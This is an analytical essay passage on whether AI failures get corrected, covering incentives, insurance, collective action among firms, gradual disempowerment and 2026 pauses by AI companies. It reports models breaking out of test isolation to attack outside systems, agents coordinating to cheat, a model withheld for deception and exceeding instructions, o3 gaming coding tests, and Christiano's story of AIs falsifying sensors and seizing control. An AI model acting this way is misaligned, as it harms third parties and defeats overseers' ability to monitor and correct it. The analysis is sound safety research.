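Enforcement is the hardest part to transfer from human agents to AI agents. A principal can dismiss a human agent, sue them or damage their reputation. Fines and prison don't deter an AI agent, and switching it off may be disruptive if important work depends on it. Giving it a wish for freedom, so that it had something to lose, would also create a reason for it to resist being switched off.

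These difficulties apply mainly to the AI system itself, but the company behind it cares about money and reputation. Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible to outsiders and to make someone liable for what they do. If that works, correction depends on whether the *company* gains by fixing a fault, which markets and courts have long influenced.

### Where safety has paid

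In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can keep under control by familiar means, much as they did with electricity. They expect market forces to provide most of that control, with regulation filling the gaps, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They argue that a system that took commands too literally would fail at minor jobs, so nobody would trust it with important ones.

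Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that markets are always enough. Companies competed by neglecting safety in American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Customers could not easily judge whether a product was safe, and workers could not easily judge whether a factory was, so companies could leave other people to pay for accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this kind of competition ended once regulation made companies bear those costs.

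Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious and open about its safety record, leads the field in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and lost its licence, and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much its approach would hurt the company. They believe safety contributed to these differences in commercial success.

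Four companies are a small sample, and they differed in money and technology. The link is clearest for Cruise, where a regulator took away the company's licence. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's combination of markets and regulation more than markets alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample. Companies use AI to choose what appears in feeds, and critics blame these systems for many social problems. They accept that market forces arguably failed to align the companies' revenue with the public good, and that regulators were slow. They give two reasons for the contrast with transport. After a crash, people can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and if it was, the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. The effects of a feed are so hard to trace that researchers still disagree about them. Society has also had more than a century to develop standards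 for transport, and people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety in the early decades of the car.

A small calculation shows how much tracing matters. Let F be the cost of fixing a fault, B what the company earns from leaving it in place, t the chance that someone traces the harm to the company, and D what the company then loses in damages, fines and custom. If fixing the fault removes that risk, it pays when

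t × D > F + B

Suppose a company would have to spend $10 million to fix a fault and give up the $20 million the fault brings in, while exposure would cost it $100 million. If the chance of tracing the harm is 90%, as it might be after a crash, the company gains $60 million on average by fixing the fault. If the chance is 5%, it loses $25 million on average by fixing it. The company can therefore have a financial reason to leave the fault in place without anyone there being unusually greedy.

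Sycophancy is a hard case because B is positive while t is low. In experiments, people were more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them, so a company that reduces the flattery may lose some customers. It may still reduce it to protect its reputation or because its staff think it right, but its users' choices alone don't give it a reason to.

D also has an upper limit, since a company can't pay more than it has. A company with $1 billion that causes $50 billion of damage bears at most 2% of the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar problem with very large companies, whose eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort if they had already caused a catastrophe. They think the better remedy is to prevent so much power from gathering in one company. They also exclude military AI from their argument. They had not yet seen companies adopt AI very quickly for important tasks,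 but they warn that regulators might act too late if that happened.

### Models trained to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train AI directly on market success. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. A larger model simulated an audience of 20 different people, who read two competing messages and picked the one they preferred.

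El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Each trained model competed against its untrained version on products, candidates and articles it had not seen in training. Another AI model compared each message with its source and flagged false or misleading claims, and human evaluators validated this check.

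The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference.

| Setting and model | Win rate against the untrained version | Messages flagged as deceptive before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
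| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was 189%, in Qwen's social media posts, but that was only about three more deceptive posts in every hundred. Llama's posts won more often and also became more accurate, so a model can do better with an audience without becoming less honest.

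Some of the paper's headline figures exaggerate the link between sales and deception. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

The figures also show that most of the success did not depend on lying. Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 percentage points, while the share of deceptive pitches rose by about 0.3 points. Even if every additional deceptive pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, deception would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. For Qwen's social media posts, it would explain at most about two fifths. Unless the checks missed a lot of deception, a company selling products this way could remove most of the new lies and keep nearly all of the new sales.

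This supports the view that companies can be trusted to correct such failures, as long as they look for them. A company that watched only sales would see an improvement. In a test with real people, 520 of 925 choices (56%) favoured the trained Llama model's pitch. This doesn't show that people liked being deceived, because very few of the pitches were deceptive.

The simulation also left out most of the ways a seller can lose by lying. The audience chose between messages and never received the product. One trained model invented the claim that a watch case was made of silicone. A real buyer could check the case on opening the package and report the error in a review. Such a claim may also break American law on deceptive sales practices. Another model changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80 in a social media post, which few readers would check. Experiments that include returns, reviews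 and repeat customers could show how much of the deception would remain. It would probably persist most where buyers can't judge the goods even after using them.

### Lawsuits and insurers

Courts can make a company pay for harm that its customers would overlook, which gives its insurers a reason to care how it behaves. By 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. They cited lawsuits such as one by Wolf River Electric, which sought at least $110 million from Google.

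In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. One removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising harms from a general liability policy. Another applies only to advertising and similar personal harms, and the third only to products and completed work. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also sought exclusions, and state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

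Although the new wording allows insurers to exclude AI, Jergler's sources did not expect to know how widely insurers would use it until policies came up for renewal. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may still cover some losses involving AI, such as supply disruption caused by a failed logistics system. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

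Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that other insurers, including CFC, were instead adding explicit cover for AI. Some British insurers did the same, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, while American insurers concentrated on exclusions.

Businesses want to buy such cover. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance research body, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90% were interested in insurance against the risks of generative AI, and two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Interest tended to be higher among companies that used AI heavily or had already had a serious incident. This is a problem for an insurer that can't tell risky customers from safe ones, because the most eager buyers may be the most expensive to cover.

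The size of possible losses is another obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that insurers were especially concerned about correlated losses, which hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, it is very unlikely to pay more than $20 million that year. If the companies all use the same AI model and a failure would hit all of them at once, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion, which might bankrupt it.

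Insurers' caution supports the critics of the slow failure story in one respect, since companies with money at stake noticed a shared AI risk before it had produced a disaster. But insurers gain by avoiding the risk, which doesn't necessarily reduce it. A business without cover has more reason to be careful, provided it knows about the exclusion and has enough money to lose, but it also loses an outside inspector. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues for rewarding good practice instead of excluding AI, as a home insurer might offer a discount for a burglar alarm. For this to work, insurers have to know which precautions reduce losses, and they have few past claims to learn from.

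Even a thriving insurance market would cover only harm that someone can claim for. A company can show that it lost a contract after an AI system made a false statement about it. A user whose chatbot has gradually strengthened a false belief will probably never file a claim, so no insurer will charge the chatbot's developer more for it. Correcting this kind of harm depends on making it easier to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and rules that require companies to report harmful incidents. In the example of the $10 million fix, such measures would only need to raise the chance of tracing the harm from 5% to 35% to make the repair worth its cost.

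## Whether those who want to stop can act together

A company may know that its system does harm and want to fix it, but still carry on because its rivals would gain if it stopped alone. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each gains by carrying on. A failure can then continue even though everyone involved can see it.

### A game with two firms

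Suppose two firms sell chatbots that flatter their users, and both firms know it. Each can correct its chatbot or leave it as it is. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| | Firm B corrects | Firm B does not correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A corrects** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 10 |
| **Firm A does not correct** | A earns 10, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

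If B removes its flattery, A earns 10 by keeping its own and 8 by removing it. If B keeps its flattery, A earns 4 by keeping its own and 2 by removing it. A therefore earns more by keeping the flattery whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both keep it and earn 4 each, though each would earn 8 if both removed it. More evidence of the harm would not change this, because neither firm doubts the harm.

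A penalty can change the outcome. If a firm that doesn't correct loses P, its profit falls to 10 − P or 4 − P, so correcting becomes the better choice in both columns once P is greater than 2. The penalty could be a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of customers who disapprove.

But a regulator has to catch the firm first. If it catches gaming only one time in ten, a fine of F costs the firm F/10 on average, so F has to be more than 20, twice the most a firm can earn in a year. If it caught half of all cases, a fine just above 4 would be enough. Competitors therefore find it harder to stop together when the harm is hard to see.

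Firms might manage without a regulator if they deal with each other year after year. Suppose each corrects as long as the other does, but gives up for good once it catches the other cheating. Cheating earns an extra 2 this year and risks losing 4 in every later year. If q is the yearly chance of catching a cheat, and d is how much a firm values next year's profit relative to this year's, both will keep correcting if

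d ≥ 1 / (1 + 2q)

If cheating is always detected, d, the weight a firm gives to later years, needs to be only a third, which even an impatient firm could meet. If cheating is detected one time in ten, d has to be at least 0.83. A firm may not value later years that highly if it expects the first company with far more capable AI to win the market permanently, because it doubts the competition will last that long.

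The game applies only where a firm would lose money by correcting a failure when its rivals don't. A company whose chatbot deletes users' files loses customers, so it gains by fixing the chatbot even if no rival does the same.

### Where the penalty comes from

Companies and governments need customers, workers and voters, so these groups can penalise them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need and most of people's influence with it.

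Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep large institutions on their side. People do it deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a product. They also do it without intending to, because the institutions depend on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than it seems to, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

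Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can reliably buy coffee because many others earn a living by growing, shipping and serving it, and because the buyers earn money from useful work of their own. If AI did the work more cheaply, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

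States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That gave rulers a reason to educate their subjects and, in many countries, to grant them political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on their taxes. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines might also become less responsive.

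Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas without human help, an ideology could do far more damage to people and still survive.

This can happen even if every AI system does just what its operator asked. People hand over work and decisions because AI handles them better or more cheaply, and those who refuse lose out to those who don't, as in the two-firm game.

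The game can also show why people might be surprised to lose their influence. Suppose people can penalise a firm only by refusing to work for it or buy from it, and that the penalty is 5h, where h is the share of the firm's work and sales that depends on people. The penalty is 5 when h is 100% and 3 when h is 60%. Firms still correct in both cases, so nothing seems to have changed. When h falls below 40%, the penalty is less than 2 and firms stop correcting. Real penalties would not fall so neatly, but a long record of successful correction would be poor evidence of safety if the pressure behind it had been shrinking all the time.

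Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to make up for the weakness of another only moves the burden. If workers lost their wages, for example, the government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes, so they would have less leverage over it just when they relied on it most. Companies that profit from AI can also spend part of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

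The argument is plausible but hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues say themselves, there is no society that runs without human labour to study. Oil states are the closest comparison, and they don't all behave alike. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one since, which suggests that institutions can outlive some of the dependence that helped produce them. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so the comparison is limited.

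Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to detect the process early. Economists could measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and track what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make. If those figures rose steeply for years while governments remained as responsive to voters as before, the theory would look weaker.

### Owners, voters and their AI advisers

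Tom Davidson is not convinced. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax whatever is left. For example, if AI systems received 40% of all income, a 50% tax on that share, paid out to the public, would leave people with 80% of all income.

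Davidson makes similar points about culture and the state. He argues that people with money would still choose which films, news and companions to pay for, and that the officials and executives who hold formal power would have little reason to give it up. He sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own capital, since a person can stay competitive by letting an AI invest for them without supervision.

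He also thinks that the leaders involved could cooperate, because perhaps dozens of people control the few leading countries and AI companies, and they deal with one another repeatedly. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would all compete until they had lost control if they had truthful AI to warn them. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

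This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody would keep control, but it gives much less reason to think that most people would. Davidson himself finds the paper's argument far more convincing as an account of how most people might lose power to a small group of owners and officials, even if that group never set out to seize it. Most people own little capital, so the 80% in the tax example would reach them only if the government chose to pay it out. Whether anyone corrected a failure that hurt the public but not the owners would depend on what the owners wanted.

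The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the optimistic case that people could use AI advisers to avoid losing power. If developers can reliably make an AI system serve one person's interests at little extra cost, people could ask their AI what would happen under different laws or company structures. If it told them that they were about to lose all their power, they would choose something else. His argument doesn't require people to cooperate, because he expects shareholders' and board members' desire to keep their power to be enough to leave at least some people in charge.

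A member of the paper's team replied that fully aligned advisers might still fail to solve collective-action problems, though he wasn't certain. He imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to make threats that nobody could take back. A state with a weaker diplomat might refuse to share power at all, for fear of being gradually cheated through a complicated agreement. He considered it an open question whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

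In the two-firm game, a perfectly loyal adviser to firm A would recommend not correcting, because that earns A more whatever B does. The adviser's loyalty and intelligence don't change the payoffs in the table. Advisers would help if they could make promises the other side could check, or design a penalty both firms would accept. That would raise q or P. There is some reason to expect AI to be good at this, since it can inspect far more evidence than a human inspector, but both firms would have to trust it.

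Other replies questioned whether people would have such advisers, or listen to them. Companies and governments develop most AI systems, so a system may serve an institution's interests over those of any person in it. On this view, even prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them. An organisation that stopped to consult people might also be too slow to compete with one that let its AI decide.

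A commenter added that many agreements need nearly everyone to take part. If half the decision-makers let their AI advisers negotiate a treaty to stop a race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. Such agreements are therefore much less likely to hold when they involve more parties. If each company has an independent 95% chance of keeping an agreement, three companies will all keep it about 86% of the time, but twenty will do so only about 36% of the time.

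Davidson also imagines twenty leading AI companies when he tries to make the best case *for* gradual disempowerment. In his scenario, these companies are spread over several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers. Firms gain by using AI systems that are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as anyone's. They prefer AI advisers that play down the danger, and a shrinking minority who want the truth fall behind. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected.

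The disagreement therefore depends partly on how many companies have to agree, which people can observe. Three companies with a clear lead could probably reach a deal that twenty could not.

### Companies that stopped in 2026

The game predicts that no company will stop alone if stopping loses it money. OpenAI held back three times between July and September 2026 without waiting for an agreement with its rivals.

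The first time followed a break-in by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the incident. The company was testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

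OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in the company's safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the statement in August.

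The company also changed its rules for later incidents. Its new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Because stopping is now the default, it depends less on whether a manager is willing to lose time.

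These precautions cost money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. A rival with the same computers that skipped the monitoring could do about 20% more of that work, which is the kind of advantage described in the two-firm game.

The second pause came in September. An AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controlled its internet access and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run when it discovered the gap, and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the pause was over by 1 October.

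The company was also under outside pressure. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites that summer. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online without being asked.

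The third decision concerned a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI gave up a model that people had expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks done without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

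These decisions are good evidence for critics of the slow failure story, who expect companies to stop when something goes badly wrong. A company in a fierce race stopped by itself and accepted delays.

But these three cases may not be examples of a collective-action problem, because correcting alone may have been more profitable, or at least safer, than not correcting. The break-in damaged OpenAI's own systems and a named company that could complain. A model that deceives its users and ignores the limits of a task is a worse product and might cause an expensive accident.

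The decisions also caused less delay than they might seem to. The first pause lasted two weeks and covered only some training, and the second was over within days of the announcement. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the cancelled model, in November. A company a few months ahead of its rivals can lose a few weeks and keep its lead, but nobody has yet seen whether it would accept a delay of a year.

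But OpenAI's competitor Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that criticised Anthropic for this, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A firm that commits to pausing alone promises to accept the 2 in the table if its rivals carry on, so the game predicts that such promises will not last.

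Anthropic can still pause without having promised to, as OpenAI did. But a promise lets the other firms know what to expect. Without promises, each firm has to guess what the others will do, and a firm that guesses wrongly is left with the payoff of 2.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had accessed real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Condon reports that by September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Two firms stuck at 4 would do the same if they preferred 8, but so might two leading firms hoping it would hold back everyone behind them. We can't tell from their statements alone which motive they had.

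OpenAI's proposals at least fit the first explanation. OpenAI argues that AI companies have to act together to pace development, and that governments should change the companies' incentives and help with monitoring. In the game's terms, it is asking for a higher P and a higher q. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement-learning run without structured safety documents. Such a rule would place the same kind of burden on every firm, so none would lose by going first. OpenAI admits, though, that documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are still an aspiration.

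OpenAI stopped each time in response to something definite: a break-in, a connection that should have been impossible, or a bad result in a safety test. The GPT-6.1 Astra case comes closest to a proxy failure, since models can learn deception by gaming their training scores, and OpenAI caught the problem before release and before anyone was harmed. None of these stops was a response to a gradual change, such as users coming to rely on flattering advice over several years or engineers reading a smaller share of the code each quarter. OpenAI did withdraw a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, but that flattery was sudden and obvious enough for users to notice.

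### Governments and voters

A government can impose the penalty that competing firms can't impose on themselves. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not create a licence. A voluntary scheme gives little help to a firm that wants to test more carefully but fears losing a month to its rivals, because the rivals can stay out.

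The government had stronger means. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

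A government can take a leading model off the market for almost three weeks, which is a far larger penalty than most fines. This counts against the idea that AI companies are already too powerful to stop. But a penalty changes a firm's choice only if the firm knows how to avoid it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders could not tell which faults would lead to a ban, or whether spending more on safety would make one less likely. The June action also concerned only two models, and gave companies no reason to correct a fault that builds up slowly across all models.

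Governments face the same game among themselves, but no higher authority can fine them. In September Trump and Xi agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and to coordinate on keeping it safe. According to Condon, Trump then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Sharing information makes it easier to notice a danger and perhaps to check what the other side is doing, but it doesn't change each country's reward for continuing.

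Voters could change that reward for their own politicians, and many seem unhappy with the pace of AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities in both parties, while only 8% said too slowly. A politician who wanted to slow AI down would have sympathisers, but the poll measures general unease and doesn't show what people would give up for a slowdown, or whether AI would decide their vote. Patients in the English appointments case could complain about one rule that one prime minister could change, whereas people worried that AI is developing too fast have no equivalent demand to make.

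In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should mostly avoid stopping AI companies from releasing their products. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has shown harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models seems to fit at least part of this description, since the government used executive power against the company that built the models rather than someone who had misused them.

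Kapoor and Narayanan think such measures would also fail. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, so inspectors can try to control them. AI has no such bottleneck, and they expect rivals to match the best models within months. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, a government would need ever stricter rules, perhaps including bans on models that anyone can download. They recall that American officials once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later abandoned most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

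They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could pay people to find security holes in school and hospital software, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully.

Resilience avoids part of the collective-action problem. A hospital that repairs its software is safer even if no other hospital does the same, and no AI company has to hold back first. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs many more people to act than a ban does. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to work together, and somebody has to warn thousands of local organisations in time. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's efforts so far as underwhelming, and think this is one reason drastic action by the president looks attractive.

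Their examples are attacks, in which someone uses AI to break into a computer or make a weapon. A slow proxy failure has no attacker to keep out, but institutions could prepare for one in a similar way. The city that lets AI handle complaints against its police could keep enough trained staff to take the work back, and keep funding an independent survey of residents. It could do this without any other city's agreement, but it would have to pay every year for staff it seldom used, while neighbouring cities saved the money and reported equally good figures.

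## Whether a fix removes the failure or only its signs

The fifth condition for correction is that a repair addresses the cause of the failure, and a drop in reports can't show whether it has. Suppose a company finds that its coding agent has been passing tests by rewriting them. The company could move the test files somewhere the agent can't change them, or penalise the agent in training whenever a monitor catches it tampering. Reports of tampering would probably fall either way. But the penalty still leaves a reward for any tampering the monitor misses, so the fall might only mean that the agent has become harder to catch.

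### A catastrophe made of sensible repairs

In 2021 Christiano published a second story about AI failure, in which people fix almost everything they notice. In the story, AI systems run factories, invest savings, audit accounts and help plan for war. People can no longer follow the details, so they judge the systems by results, and at first the systems game those results crudely.

| What goes wrong | How people repair it |
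|---|---|
| An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the account looks healthy until the client tries to withdraw | They penalise advisers in training for any investment that later turns out to be a fraud |
| A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output | They train on the corrected figures, add a large penalty and audit the auditors |
| In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt its communications so that all seems well | They add satellites and other independent sources |
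| Drones that nobody can trace to an owner become able to steal and kidnap | They add cameras and record-keeping so that someone always answers for the damage |

Each repair is sensible. Penalizing fraud discovered later makes an adviser consider next year's results as well as this month's. Adding cameras makes corrupting any one of them less useful. The repairs work for years, and people become healthier, richer and better educated.

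In the police example, complaints were C = qH, where H was the number of bad incidents and q the share that led to a complaint. The systems in Christiano's story lose reward in proportion to C. They can lower C by doing less harm or by keeping more of the harm out of the reports. Every repair makes q harder to reduce, so honest work remains the easier option for a long time. But nobody can reward the systems directly for a low H, because people learn about H only through the reports.

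Eventually machines build and maintain the sensors, keep the records and judge the audits. People can't tell whether a factory makes household goods or weapons without asking another AI system, which they have also trained to make sure nothing ever causes trouble. In the end the AI systems seize or destroy the sensors, falsify the data so that the reports keep looking perfect, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

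Christiano wrote that the alignment problem in the story was somewhat harder than he expected and the outcome worse, but that society handled AI more competently than he expected. He placed the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He could also imagine a messier version, in which AI systems commit fraud and theft everywhere and the mechanisms for correcting them collapse much earlier.

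### Inspectors with a reason to expose the others

Seizing the world's cameras without leaving a trace would take an enormous effort. One reader asked why inspector AIs couldn't earn large rewards by exposing the plan. People would have to win over only a few of the many systems that would need to stay silent.

Christiano replied that if inspectors could explain the plot in terms people understood, people would hardly need to set AI systems against each other, because they could train some systems to explain the risks. The plot in his story therefore has to consist of steps that don't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every catch. It might depend on interactions between computer systems that no person can work out, or on new AI systems designed by other AI systems. Experiments to settle the question might cost far too much. He called this one of the main ways the story was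 more pessimistic than his usual expectations.

His reply assumes a lot. An inspector doesn't have to explain the whole plot if it can show people one forged record, or a camera whose picture doesn't match the street in front of it. It could also build a reputation by making predictions that people can check a week later. The story works only if all such evidence is missing, too technical, or controlled by the systems the inspector accuses. People must also have kept building things they couldn't check, which they do in the story because their country would be militarily weak if it stopped alone.

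Christiano's story does include suspicious inspectors, but they can never demonstrate the danger they report. Suppose one factory in a thousand secretly makes weapons. An inspector that flags this factory and ten harmless ones gives people eleven buildings to search, which is very useful. If it flags 500 harmless ones instead of ten, people will soon stop listening. Even a short list is useful only if people can recognise a weapons factory when they search it, and in the story they find only machines they don't understand.

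Today people can usually understand the evidence. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to run AI agents that devised fixes for alignment failures and to review the agents' records for cheating. The review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these agents had rerun the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and eight had tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. So a model can detect cheating by copies of itself when assigned to review them, and in these cases the agents had written down what they were doing. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

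But copies of a model may not expose each other unprompted. Before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 copies set up a shared message board to discuss how to cheat on a hacking test. The writer Scott Alexander, drawing on METR's investigation, reports that over 90% of those on the board at the time joined the attack. Some expressed ethical doubts, but this very rarely changed what they did. The episode suggests that people would have to build and reward inspectors deliberately. It doesn't refute the reader's objection, because the agents were taking a test and had no duty to inspect each other.

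### Gaming on coding tests, 2025 to 2026

Coding tests are a good place to look for Christiano's pattern on a small scale, because testers can compare what an agent did with what they asked for. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 gamed software tasks. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the answer the grader had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the step needed to time the program properly.

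METR found that o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on one large set of tasks, but in at least 30% on a set where it could see the whole scoring program. On one task in that second set, o3 eventually gamed the scoring in every run.

METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, so ignorance of that intention was not the cause. METR also tried to fix the problem by adding an instruction, and ran each version of one task 20 times.

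| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to game it |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the work against Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

Twenty runs are too few to tell 70% from 80%, but any large effect would have shown up.

Developers can instead have a monitor look for gaming and penalise it in training. METR warned that this might drive gaming underground, and reported that OpenAI had already seen models respond to such training by cheating in ways that were harder to detect. A little algebra shows why. Let an answer that passes earn 1, and let s be the chance that honest work passes. If the monitor catches a form of gaming with probability d and imposes a penalty P, gaming pays better than honest work when

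(1 − d) − dP > s, or d < (1 − s) / (1 + P)

When honest work passes 30% of the time (s = 0.3) and the penalty is 1 (P = 1), the threshold is 35%. Training discourages any form of gaming that the monitor catches more often than this, and still favours forms it catches less often. Raising the penalty to 9 lowers the threshold to 7%, so harsher penalties help as long as the monitor rarely flags honest work. On a harder task where honest work passes only 5% of the time, a penalty of 1 leaves the threshold at 47.5%. This is consistent with a finding MIRI reports, that models which don't game standard tasks may start gaming again on harder versions.

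METR suggested that when the monitor finds an exploit, developers repair the scoring program instead of punishing the model. The exploit then no longer raises the model's score, however well the model hides it.

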